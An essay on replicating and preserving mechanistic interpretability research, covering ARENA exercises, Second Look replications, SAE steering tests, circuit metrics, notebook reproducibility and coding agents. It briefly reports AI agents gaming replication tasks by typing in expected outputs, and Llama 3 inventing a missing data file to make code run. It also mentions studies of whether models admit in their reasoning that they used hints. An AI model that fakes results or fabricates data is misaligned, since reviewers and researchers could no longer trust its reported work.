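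Lan and colleagues write the usual condition for such a circuit as follows. Let F(M, C) measure how far the behaviour of a circuit C departs from that of the full model M. The circuit is minimal if removing any component k makes the match worse:

F(M, C∖{k}) > F(M, C)

Backup heads make it harder to measure whether a head is necessary. If heads A and B do the same job and either is enough, removing only one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. A researcher can remove B before measuring A, but each bar in the chart then depends on which other heads the researcher removed first. A student who copies those choices should get the same bars, even if the choices were poor.

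A matching chart therefore tests the code more than the explanation. Lan and colleagues point to a public comment by a researcher who tested the same circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the replacements should preserve the model's behaviour. The researcher recovered only fractions of the original logit difference, but was somewhat unsure how to interpret the numbers.

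The superposition exercises started from Anthropic's notebook for *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper about small networks that have to represent more features than they have dimensions. Early versions were close to the notebook with a few lines removed. McDougall later moved further from it, and one of his changes concerned feature dimensionality, the share of a dimension that each feature gets. If Wᵢ is the direction for feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one, then

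Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Two features pointing in opposite directions along one line each have a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Five unit-length features spaced evenly around a circle have 2/5 each. Anthropic's notebook did this calculation inside a plotting function. McDougall thought the concept worth learning and made it a separate exercise. Someone who only reran the notebook would have got the right plot but could easily have missed the idea.

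McDougall also added material on SAEs. Students apply one to the toy model, and he built animations that helped him check whether his resampling of dead features worked. The toy model allows a cleaner test than a language model does, because the experimenter knows the toy model's true features. The last part, on an SAE trained on a language model, again started from one of Nanda's notebooks.

McDougall built the function-vectors set mostly from a paper by David Bau's group. A function vector comes from the activations of a model reading examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites. Adding the vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model do the same task. McDougall learned the basic syntax of nnsight from an NDIF demo, then worked through the paper section by section. Some of its authors were collaborating with him and answered questions, and nnsight's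 developers helped on Discord.

Of the three sets, this one involved the most new code and came closest to a replication. As with the spread of the TEA laser, McDougall could ask the people who had done the work first. The set therefore can't serve as evidence that the paper was enough, though it doesn't prove the paper was insufficient, because asking was easy and McDougall had no reason to avoid it.

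One exercise in the set came out of McDougall's own confusion. His first draft extracted the vector in one run and inserted it in another. When he realised that nnsight could do both in a single run, he drew a diagram to understand how, and both the diagram and a single-run version ended up in the course.

### What ARENA leaves out, and what it added in 2026

McDougall looks for topics that are active research areas, teach both theory and coding, and need little computing power. He left out what he called "causal tracing" partly because few people were still working on it. He also thought students would find it unsatisfying, since it involves carefully following an exact algorithm and contains few separate ideas. The obvious model to practise on was Redwood Research's bracket classifier, but the published work on it was long and specific to that model.

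These reasons fit causal scrubbing, which Redwood developed, much better than causal tracing, a technique for locating where a model stores facts. McDougall probably meant causal scrubbing. If so, the course had students rebuild the indirect-object circuit but left out the test that had cast doubt on it.

These criteria are sensible for a course, but they skew the sample of results. McDougall wants each section to end with a satisfying plot or model output. A finding that failed to replicate during his weekend attempt would make a poor exercise, so students would probably never see it. The success of ARENA's exercises is therefore weak evidence of how often interpretability papers replicate.

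In late February 2026 McDougall released eight new exercise sets, each with a day or two of material. In the one on attribution graphs, students build a graph themselves, writing the hooks, the backward passes and the pruning step, before they use the circuit-tracer library. A student who followed Anthropic's pruning pseudocode literally would therefore run into its mistake about the order of multiplication. Students could also compare their own edges with the library's, which would test both programs.

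Other sets stay closer to existing work. The exercises on activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, mostly follow a published demo notebook. McDougall added a section on comparing models and an exercise where students write the main function themselves. The set on linear probes replicates *The Geometry of Truth*, which found that true and false statements separate cleanly in a model's activations. A set on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly more generally, includes a steering experiment that fails, and students have to work out why. Few courses teach this kind of judgement, although McDougall chose the failure in advance and knows the explanation.

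ARENA used to recommend completing the exercises without a coding assistant, but McDougall now leans towards letting students use language models to speed up the work and do by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile. This is reasonable for learning. But the solutions are public, so they may well be in an assistant's training data, in which case its code would be a weak independent check.

### Does a finished exercise test the paper?

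A finished exercise should have code that is reasonably independent of the original to count as a replication. ARENA students write some functions themselves, but other people write the surrounding notebook, the tests and the library, and often the same people work on more than one of these. Nanda, for example, wrote TransformerLens and the notebooks behind several ARENA sections, and ARENA's introductory interpretability exercises also introduce TransformerLens. If the library stored the wrong activation, the demo, the model solution and the student's answer could all be wrong in the same way.

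Using a different model and different data matters less than it first appears. The indirect-object paper makes a claim about GPT-2 Small, so GPT-2 Small is the right model to test. New prompts would be more informative than a new model because the circuit might depend on the wording of the original sentences, and a student who uses only the supplied prompts cannot test for that.

The decisive problem is that an exercise has almost no room to fail. The course comes with expected answers, and a student who gets a different one will look for a bug until the numbers match. How much a success should raise confidence in a claim depends on the ratio

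P(success if the claim is true) / P(success if the claim is false)

Suppose an independent replication would succeed 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A success is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so a reader who started at even odds should become 80% confident in it. A tested exercise might succeed 95% of the time in either case, since students are repeating a calculation that McDougall has already checked. Its success should therefore leave the reader at 50%, however many students complete it.

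McDougall, by contrast, did not know whether every step would work when he spent a weekend working from the function-vectors paper, so a failure would have been informative. An exercise set can therefore contain one partial replication, done before any student used it. Students can add to it by going beyond the set steps, for instance by trying the indirect-object circuit on their own sentences.

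Even then, the result would need a public record. ARENA publishes exercises and solutions, and its users report bugs on Slack, but it has no register showing how many people tried to reproduce a result under new conditions and how many failed. Without one, people will hear mostly about the successes.

### Replications that could fail

Second Look Research set out in 2026 to provide such tests. Zephaniah Roe, one of its researchers, describes its summer fellowship as a programme of the University of Chicago's XLab in which fellows replicate "load-bearing" AI safety papers. One of their targets, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), argues that adversarial examples, small changes to an input that make a network misclassify it, can exploit the overlap between features that share dimensions.

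Their toy classifier has an encoder W_e, which squeezes k features into m dimensions, and a decoder W_d, which scores the classes. If the scores are linear in the input, changing the input by δ moves the gap between a target class t and the true class s by

(w_t − w_s) · W_e δ

where w_t and w_s are rows of W_d. For a change of fixed length, the best attack therefore points along W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s). The fellows checked whether a standard search for attacks finds this direction. It did, with a cosine similarity of 1.00, compared with 0.92 to 0.97 in the paper.

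The fellows added a stricter control than ordinary random directions, whose near-zero similarity to the best attack makes 0.97 look impressive. They used only random directions that also fool the classifier. In the smallest model, these had a similarity of 0.64 to the best attack, so part of the agreement there comes from choosing attacks that work. In the largest model the figure was only 0.21, which makes the paper's claim look stronger.

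They also confirmed that robust accuracy, the percentage of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack, falls as more features share the same dimensions. The individual numbers differed, as these results for m = 5 show:

| Features per dimension | Paper | Released code | Second Look's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 87.2 | 97.0 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 59.0 | 66.4 | 50.6 |
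| 4 | 33.5 | 36.7 | 30.1 |

According to the paper, the attack starts from random positions and restarts several times, but the released code did not do this. The fellows followed the text, which made their attack stronger, and they attribute their lower accuracies mainly to that. Someone who only reran the released code would have seen accuracy rise from 95.0 to 97.0 between the first two rows, contrary to the paper's claim of a steady fall, and might have concluded that the claim was wrong when the problem was a weak attack. Finding this required both writing new code and reading the paper, because the text described the correct setting.

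Where the paper left out training details, the fellows made reasonable assumptions. When their results differed qualitatively from the paper's, they investigated further or contacted the authors. This is good practice because a failed replication is otherwise hard to interpret. The claim may be false, or it may be true but depend on a step that nobody wrote down.

A case outside interpretability shows how hard that can be to settle. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post about research at Redwood, revisited an Anthropic study of whether models admit in their written reasoning that they used a hint. The project could not match the published figures for DeepSeek-R1. R1 followed incorrect hints far less often than Anthropic had reported, and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, rated its reasoning as far more open about them. Anthropic had not published the exact judge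 prompt, so the project had to use a new one. With Claude 3 Opus as judge, the openness score came close to the original. Two hosting services gave similar results, and the difference in how often R1 followed hints remains unexplained.

The failure is public, so others can look for the cause. The project was also fairly quick, taking about 28 hours of the researcher's time, including 22 to 24 for the write-up. Roe had earlier estimated that a junior researcher could check how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours, not counting the write-up. Another team objected that their own attempt had taken much longer.

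Some public failures are less informative. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a method for reading words from a model's intermediate activations. The older logit lens beat it at every layer. The author had fitted the new lens on 30 text sequences, compared with about 1,000 in the original work. Using 150 changed little, so lack of data is a less likely explanation, though still possible. GPT-2 may also be a poor model for the method. In invited commentaries on the Anthropic paper that used the lens (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda replicated some of the paper's findings on a different open-weight model. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence about GPT-2, or about this way of fitting the lens, than about whether the method works at all.

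### Anthropic's SAE claims on Llama 3.1

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic claimed that SAEs find interpretable features in the large model Claude 3 Sonnet, and that researchers can steer it with these features. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because they do not have the model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tested both claims on Llama 3.1 8B instead. They assumed that similar models learn similar features, so their study is a replication only to the extent that Anthropic meant its claims to apply beyond Claude.

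They used Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features at each of the model's 32 layers. They accessed the SAEs through Neuronpedia, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the feature labels. Their study therefore shares more components with other work than Second Look's toy classifier does. But unlike an ARENA student, they had no answer key.

The basic results held. A coffee feature in layer 18 fired on words about coffee in English, German and Japanese, though it missed some specialist terms such as "portafilter". It responded more strongly to test sentences that were more closely related to coffee. With a steering coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. With a coefficient of −2, its text about a product grown in Brazil for Swedish breakfasts changed from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural". More abstract features, for sadness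 and for hypothetical statements, also behaved consistently with their labels.

Other features did not fit their labels so well. One with a label about exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fired on photographic exposure. Another, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote about lowering a "casket" instead. They also found that steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make output chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

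Ronge and colleagues conclude that steering is too fragile for safety-critical use and that the field should put more effort into predicting and controlling what models output. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern when safety is at stake, which is a fair objection to relying on these features for safety. However, their examples are not a representative sample, so they do not show how common the failures are.

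The coffin example counts more against the automatic label than against the SAE. The feature's activations agree with its effect on the output, and "words containing coff" is easy to understand, if not very useful. The exposure feature is harder to judge, and Ronge and colleagues leave open whether it mixes several concepts or has a bad label. Size may also matter, because a smaller SAE has less room for separate features for chemical and photographic exposure. Anthropic's largest SAE had about 34 million features, roughly a thousand times as many as each of the SAEs here.

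The steering coefficients are not directly comparable either. Anthropic set a feature to a multiple of its maximum activation. Ronge and colleagues describe adding to the feature's current output that same output times the coefficient c, which gives

f_new = f + cf = (1 + c)f

Taken literally, the formula leaves an inactive feature at zero whatever the coefficient. Either the coffee feature was already slightly active on "My favorite drink is", or the software did something the formula does not include. Checking the steering code would show which. A coefficient of 5 in one paper is a different intervention from a coefficient of 5 in the other.

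### When two papers disagree

Rerunning experiments may not settle a dispute about what they mean. Lan and colleagues open with two peer-reviewed papers, one by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in 2023 and the other by Stander and colleagues in 2024, that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn group operations, such as combining two reshufflings of a list into one. In 2025 Wu and colleagues put both accounts in a common framework and found that each was partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare directly.

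A reproduction of either paper might well have succeeded and still left the two in conflict, and an ARENA exercise on either one could have produced a convincing plot. To resolve the disagreement, someone had to examine both explanations together and ask what each experiment could distinguish.

Lan and colleagues want to make this kind of work routine through continuous review. They propose a public platform where researchers can attach failed attempts, small checks and criticisms to a claim at any time, even if these are too minor for a paper. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as testing a circuit on several kinds of prompt. The platform would also track which claims depend on which evidence, so it could warn people following a claim if one of its assumptions failed. They cite the causal-scrubbing comment on the indirect-object circuit as one example of useful evidence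 that is hard to find because it sits beneath a blog post.

They praise ARENA for teaching experimental methods but note that courses do not audit particular studies. They acknowledge that their own proposal needs active users and does not have them yet. Checking other people's work does little for a researcher's career, and public reviewer profiles may not change that. They also suggest using AI systems to trace and score claims, with humans verifying the output, but the scores would be only as good as the evidence people had posted.

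A simple log of attempts would be easier to start with than the full platform. ARENA could ask students to test each result on one prompt or model outside the exercise and record what happened, including any failures.

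## Does code preserve a research capability better than a paper?

The replications in the previous section took place while the original researchers were still around, and several teams asked them for help. That help is not always available later, because laboratories change direction and researchers move on or forget what they did. A newcomer then has only the written record, usually a paper, some code, or both.

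A record preserves a research capability if a competent team with no access to the originators can use it to redo a known result and then carry out a variant. Redoing the result shows that the record is complete enough to follow. Carrying out a variant shows that the team can use the method, because they have to make decisions that the original work didn't require. This test is stricter than checking whether people remember a finding, since they may remember it long after everyone has forgotten how to obtain it.

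Imagine three such teams five years from now, working on the circuit in GPT-2 Small for the John-and-Mary task. The known result is a score of 87%, meaning that the circuit keeps 87% of the model's preference for the right name when researchers ablate everything else. The variant is to find and score the matching circuit in a newer model. One team gets the paper, one gets the code, and one gets both. The case for betting on the code team has four premises:

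1. Papers omit details on which results depend.
2. The code contains those details.
3. The code will still run.
4. Running it lets newcomers extend it.

### Details that papers omit

The best-known statement of the first premise is in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research* (1995), by the Stanford statisticians Buckheit and Donoho. They wrote that an article in computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship" and that the scholarship itself is the software and instructions that produced the figures. They credited the idea to Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist.

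Buckheit and Donoho's evidence was a set of embarrassing stories. In one, they asked a researcher for the settings behind a figure in a wavelet paper. The researcher had left them out of the paper because nobody in the group could remember them, and attempts to recreate the figure had produced only ugly results. Buckheit and Donoho admit that this story merges two true incidents. Their remedy was WaveLab, a free library of more than 700 files. It has a folder for each of their articles, with the scripts that redraw the article's figures.

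Stories like these show that papers omit settings, but they don't show how much the settings matter. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured this for circuits. Anyone who scores a circuit by ablation has to make six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate a component's whole output or only single connections between components
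- what to put in place of the original activation
- which token positions to change
- whether to start from a working prompt and damage it, or from a corrupted one and repair it
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

Miller and colleagues tabulated seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The study that reported 87% ablated whole heads, replacing their activations with averages, except at the token positions where the circuit needed them. Miller and colleagues then varied the method. Ablating single connections raised the score, and with the original token positions the median was well over 100%. This result is awkward for the study, which had defined its circuit as a set of connections. Replacing the averages with activations from another prompt lowered the score, and so did ablating at every position. Some combinations gave scores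 below 0%, meaning the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

The score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the logit gaps between the two names on two prompts are 4 and 1 in the full model, and 3 and 2 in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the full model's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original study averaged the gaps first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores on the real data. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the replacement averages.

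This is strong evidence that results depend on details, but weaker evidence that papers omit them, since Miller and colleagues found out what all seven studies had done. However, they thank Arthur Conmy for helping them understand and reproduce his automatic circuit-finding method, even though its code was public, so they don't count as a team cut off from the originators under the test above.

Later work has found that the circuits themselves are unstable, as well as their scores. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the original examples to make 100 new datasets and ran the same circuit-finding program on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.56. They suggest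 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Changing the settings had an even larger effect. In a small Llama model, two versions of the program found circuits of 10 and 28 connections for predicting a later year. The reported overlap of 0.086 means that the circuits shared only three connections. Yet they disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, respectively. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) adds that rewording the prompts can produce a substantially different circuit, and offers a method that reduces the variation from resampling.

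This helps the code team reproduce the known result but makes the variant harder. Rerunning the original program on the original data should return the original circuit, but it doesn't show that another sample of sentences might have produced a different one.

### What the released code contains

The program that produced a result must contain every setting it used, though the authors may not have released that program. In the Second Look replication, the text described an attack with random restarts, but the released code had none.

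In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps more systematically. They built MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Code, which evaluates interpretability research by running its code. They tried it on 30 research outputs, ten of which were human-written repositories for published papers. AI agents had produced the other 20. Half of these tried to reproduce known results, and half explored open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

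MechEvalAgent uses a yes-or-no checklist to assess whether the conclusions match the results, whether the code runs and reproduces the results, and whether the findings carry over to a new model or new data. For the repeat run, an agent in a fresh session gets the plan and the code but not the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. A second agent compares the outcome with the original. The agent that does the repeat run resembles the imagined code team, except that it starts work soon after the originators instead of five years later.

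Some of the released code was incomplete. One published project reported tests of whether an attacker could recover a concept erased from a model, but its repository had no code for the attacks. Another project released a notebook that would not open because the file lacked its closing brackets.

In other cases the code contained details that the report had left out. An AI agent studying how GPT-2 predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but a repeat run got 0.72. The results differed because the original run had used only the first 20 examples, which was clear from the code but not mentioned in the report. In another project, a human reviewer criticised the agent for switching to a larger model without giving a reason. The reason was in the code, which switched models only if the first one failed to load.

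Over 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that did not follow from the results. The first figure overstates the problem because an item had to pass in all three runs of the evaluation. The reproducibility checks also covered redundant code, which is harmless, and counted some errors that the original agent had fixed a few steps later. Two-thirds of the outputs came from AI agents, so the figure is weak evidence about published interpretability papers.

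Three of the study's authors evaluated the same outputs by hand, one person per output, and agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of items. They found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of these plus 51 that they had missed. They caught some subtle problems that it overlooked, including a figure reported as an average over several tasks that came from only one. They took 2.2 hours per output on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took under half an hour for the agents' projects and about an hour for those by humans.

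Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the AI evaluator had only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence against judging research by its written account alone. It is good evidence that reviewers should run code, but weaker evidence about preservation, because an evaluator without the code was bound to do badly on questions about whether the code worked. The evaluator also didn't have to rebuild the experiment from the report, as the paper team would.

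### Whether old code still runs

The largest counts come from Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix code with text and results. Interpretability researchers and biologists both use them heavily. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, collected the notebooks that went with 3,467 papers and tried to rerun them automatically.

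| Stage | Notebooks left |
|---|---|
| Found | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Listed the packages they needed | 15,817 |
| Those packages installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without errors | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as before | 879 |

Even when the listed packages installed, only 8% of notebooks gave the published output. Other counts are similarly low. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* cites a study of GitHub notebooks in which 24% ran and 4% matched the original results. According to *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), only a quarter of the R files in a study of Harvard's data archive ran on the first attempt.

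These numbers measure how often code fails on an unfamiliar machine, not how much it decays over time. The most common errors in the biomedical notebooks came from missing packages, and many of those notebooks would have failed on someone else's computer the day they were published. Errors per notebook peaked for papers published in 2021, whereas the oldest papers should have the highest rate if age were the main cause.

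Samuel and Mietchen inadvertently provide better evidence that code decays. They ran their own analysis program in 2021 and again in 2023. For the second run, they had to fix outdated functions and conflicts between packages, which they could do because they had written the program.

A missing package is also easier to fix than a broken program. In *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025) tested 42,546 notebooks from popular repositories, and 34,659 failed to run without changes. Many failed because a package or data file was missing, so they had presumably worked on the author's machine. Nguyen and colleagues classify 21.3% as not fixable by supplying what was missing, though they are inconsistent about whether that is a share of all notebooks or only of the failures.

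Llama 3, an open model from 2024, fully restored 5.4% of the failing notebooks it was asked to repair, according to the paper's abstract. Some of the repairs involved making up data. In one tutorial on classification, the model invented the missing file of social-network advertising data, and all 24 cells then ran. This is enough for someone who wants to see how the code works, but it doesn't help a team reproduce a known result, because the output is based on invented data.

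Some interpretability software also depends on something outside the project. Lucid, a library for picturing what the neurons of an image model respond to, was built on the first version of Google's TensorFlow toolkit and needs parts of the interface that the second version dropped. To run it, a team has to install an old TensorFlow with an old version of Python, or rewrite the code for a newer toolkit. OpenAI Microscope, a website OpenAI launched in 2020, offered ready-made pictures of this kind. Visitors needed no software, but they could not run the site themselves, so access depended on OpenAI keeping it online.

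Active maintenance prevents most of these failures, but it can also change what an old script computes. After TransformerLens 3.0 changed its defaults, an old script could run without errors but analyse activations that had been processed differently. The code team therefore needs the exact version of every package and of the model, as well as the code.

### Whether running code teaches people to extend it

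The most serious objection to the case for code concerns adapting it to new problems. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argues that the understanding programmers develop of a program is more important than the program itself. He calls this understanding a theory. Someone who has it can explain how the program relates to the world, justify each part, and see how a new demand fits what the program already does. Naur thought that nobody could write all of this down, because recognising that a new problem resembles an old one does not follow rules.

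His main example involves two groups of programmers. Group A had written a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. B had the full annotated program and extensive design notes, and could ask A for advice. Even so, several of B's major proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and the notes discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have spoiled the design. Members of A saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives.

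With A's help, B built a working compiler. Other programmers later took it over without that help. About ten years later, someone from A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that years of additions had made that structure useless.

Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He calls reviving a program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible". New programmers need to work alongside people who already understand it, much as Collins's laser builders did.

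The usual reply is that better documentation can give reasons as well as instructions. Naur's example counts against the idea that written reasons can transfer the whole theory, since B had them and still missed the point, but documentation only has to help a competent reader build a workable theory. In the John-and-Mary experiment, for instance, a comment could explain that average activations preserve the information that a name should come next, while zeros delete it. The comment would not teach anyone to design ablations, but it would stop a newcomer from swapping in zeros to save time.

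Naur's evidence is also thin. He describes two cases, from his own experience or that of people he knew, and neither involved a team with only documents. His other case concerns a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. Programmers who had worked on it for years easily cleared up problems that the groups running it could not solve, even with documentation and full guidance. This shows that experience helps a great deal, but not that revival is impossible. Naur himself softens the claim of impossibility when he warns that revival takes a lot of work and may produce a different theory from the original.

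Programmers can also lose their understanding of their own software, so their memories are not a safe place to keep a theory of it. About a year after publishing a method, one of WaveLab's two authors tried to apply it to new data, but he could no longer remember how his software worked and gave up. *Programming as Theory Building* (2016), a post on the research software blog Third Bit, suggests that Naur's ideas bear directly on research software, including the notebooks that people promote as a way to make research reproducible.

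Running a variant of an experiment takes more understanding if the library's designers didn't anticipate it. Trying new sentences on GPT-2 Small requires almost none. Moving to OLMo 2 requires more, because the same hook returns a different quantity there without warning. Bai and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. Every failure to generalise in their study came from a human-written repository, partly because the demonstration code suited one kind of model. Their test was also lenient, since one successful example was enough and the agent had up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset.

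Naur's account helps explain why preservation matters when a laboratory changes direction. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can pay off within 18 months, as Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update*. A change of priorities is less drastic than a team breaking up, because the people remain and outsiders can still write to them. But the researchers stop practising the old methods and have less reason to answer questions about them. If those who know attribution graphs best moved on to other work, circuit-tracer would still draw graphs, but outsiders would find it harder to learn which features to group together or when to distrust an intervention. Researchers can write this knowledge down most easily while they still use it every day.

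### What a paper preserves

A paper explains what the researchers think they have shown. Code can compute a score of 87%, but readers need to know what claim the score supports to judge whether a different score would count against it. Miller and colleagues make this point about the choice between zeros and averages. Zeros suit a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever decides that a name should come next, while averages suit one who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the name. The code shows which the original researchers used, but not whether they chose it deliberately. Researchers could explain the choice in a code comment, but they normally do so in a paper.

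A paper also needs no software beyond something to display it, so it avoids all the failures in the notebook studies.

A third advantage of papers is that people who rebuild an experiment from a description can find mistakes that rerunning the code would repeat. Miller and colleagues found one while reimplementing three circuit-finding algorithms. Earlier researchers had tested the algorithms on tiny transformers built from programs, so that the correct circuit was known in advance. One of these models computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x. A connection in it carries information about position, which is the same for every input of a given length, so swapping in activations from another input changes nothing and the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the activations to zero destroys the information, which makes the connection seem essential.

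The earlier researchers had compiled their list of correct connections by assuming that activations would be set to zero, but the algorithms they tested swapped activations, so the algorithms appeared to make errors. When Miller and colleagues revised the list to assume swapping, and made all three algorithms work on connections, each one recovered the circuit perfectly. Rerunning the original code would have reproduced the same apparent errors.

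Naur's practical advice also favors giving a new team the paper instead of the code. Rather than revive a dead program, he would discard it and let the new team solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more and might cost less. In research, the new team would set aside the old code and work from the paper.

The team with only the paper would probably find most of the important heads, but it could easily get a score far from 87% and not know which of its choices was responsible. The team with only the code would get 87% if it could rebuild the old software environment, but it might then apply the same settings to the newer model without knowing which of them still made sense. The team with both could rerun the experiment, rebuild it from the text, and investigate any difference in the results. Only this team could notice when the text and the code disagree.

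Code preserves the ability to reproduce a known result better than a paper does, as long as the code is complete and someone can run it. Code alone has no clear advantage for running a variant of the experiment, and a well-written paper may be more useful.

### Coding agents as repairers and rebuilders

AI coding agents make it easier to get old code running. Earlier tools such as DockerizeMe looked up the packages a program seemed to need and produced a fixed list. If the list was wrong, they could not revise it. An agent can install a package, read the error message and try again.

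*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, on the data and code of 54 papers. The Claude agent did much better overall. Both correctly identified all ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. The study cautiously concludes that the fragile software environment may be the main barrier to rerunning such work, and that a capable agent can get past it without human help. If this also holds for interpretability, researchers should worry less about whether their code will run in five years and more about whether they have released all of it.

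An agent may also get old code to run by replacing a missing file with invented data, as Llama 3 did, or by writing its own version of a missing package. The repaired program may no longer carry out the original experiment. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) therefore compares repair methods for R code by checking whether the repaired analysis gives the original results. This is a good reason to keep the original paper, because five years on an agent can check its results against the published numbers.

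Coding agents also produce code that fails on other machines. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) describes complete projects written by agents that were explicitly told to list every package needed. The projects often failed on a clean machine because the lists were incomplete. As agents write more of the field's code, researchers will need to test each release on a clean machine before publishing it.

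The larger change may be in what people can do with a paper alone. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) write in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that a paper "lossily compresses" the research behind it, so anyone replicating it has to work out the missing details. They built 310 tasks from 100 papers from 1990 to 2026. In each task, an agent receives the paper with one figure blacked out. The agent has an hour and a seventh of a data-centre GPU to redo the experiment, at a reduced scale if necessary, and redraw the figure.

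They trained an agent called Faraday to do this. It is a fairly small model that plans the experiments and has a larger one, GPT-5.5, write the code. An AI judge scored every attempt on five criteria, including whether the agent ran the experiment the paper describes and whether it was honest. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from AI applied to other sciences, a kind it had not trained on. It was less likely than the larger models to take shortcuts such as typing in the expected output.

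These percentages compare agents with one another, so they don't show how often a paper alone is enough. The papers were also well known and the agents had internet access, so their success may have depended partly on what other people had written about the same work. A little-known interpretability paper would be a harder and more relevant test. But rebuilding an experiment from its description used to take a researcher days or weeks, and agents now attempt it in an hour. This helps the paper team more than the code team, because reimplementation was the paper team's main burden.

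Some people now write library instructions for agents, which can include the relational tacit knowledge that people used to pick up from colleagues. Orchestra Research, rather than the library's maintainers, wrote *Saelens*, a file that Nous Research's Hermes agent loads before working with SAELens. It shows wrong and right settings side by side. For example, it marks a run with no gradual increase in the sparsity penalty as "Bad!" because features die early. It also lists what changed in version 6 of the library, so that an agent trained on older examples doesn't use removed options.

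The file may also pass on a mistake. It recommends a sparsity coefficient λ of 0.00008 for GPT-2 Small, but the maintainers' example uses 5 with the same rescaling of activations. With the loss described earlier, a coefficient 62,500 times smaller would barely encourage sparsity. The number probably comes from an older version of the library that scaled the loss differently. The file also gives targets for a finished SAE, including 50 to 200 active features per token. An agent that checked its SAE against these targets would probably find far too many active features and could trace the problem to λ.

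## Shared libraries as single points of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose loss or error disables or corrupts everything that depends on it. A wrong line in TransformerLens could affect hundreds of projects, whereas a wrong number in one agent's instruction file affects only the people whose agents load it. Shared research software can fail in four ways that need different precautions. For example, keeping an old copy of a library protects a project from changes in other software, but also preserves any error already in the copy.

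| Failure | What users lose | When they notice | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer leaves | Bug fixes, advice and support for new models | Over months | A successor, a copy under new management, or another library |
| The software underneath changes | Working scripts or correct results | At once if the script crashes, perhaps never if it runs | The old version of that software |
| A hosted service closes | Shared pages, links and free computing | The same day | A private copy, for people with the data and hardware |
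| Many studies share an error (common-mode error) | The correctness of every result that used the faulty part | Perhaps never | A second implementation, or a test with a known answer |

### Losing a maintainer

In 2025 Bryce Meyer, then the lead maintainer of TransformerLens, sought funding on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. Meyer asked for $10,000 to work on the new model loader for two months, plus $3,000 for Fabian, a regular contributor Meyer was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have let Meyer manage the library for the rest of the year.

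One supporter, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, commented that more than 500 public repositories relied on the package, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. That count probably includes abandoned projects, and it leaves out private ones. By that count, Meyer was asking for about $20 per repository, but no single project had much reason to pay for work that would benefit all of them. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, funded the two months and disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit. McDougall wrote that the library had been invaluable in creating ARENA and called this kind of maintenance "neglected and difficult". According to a later update, full-time development had funding until the end of the year.
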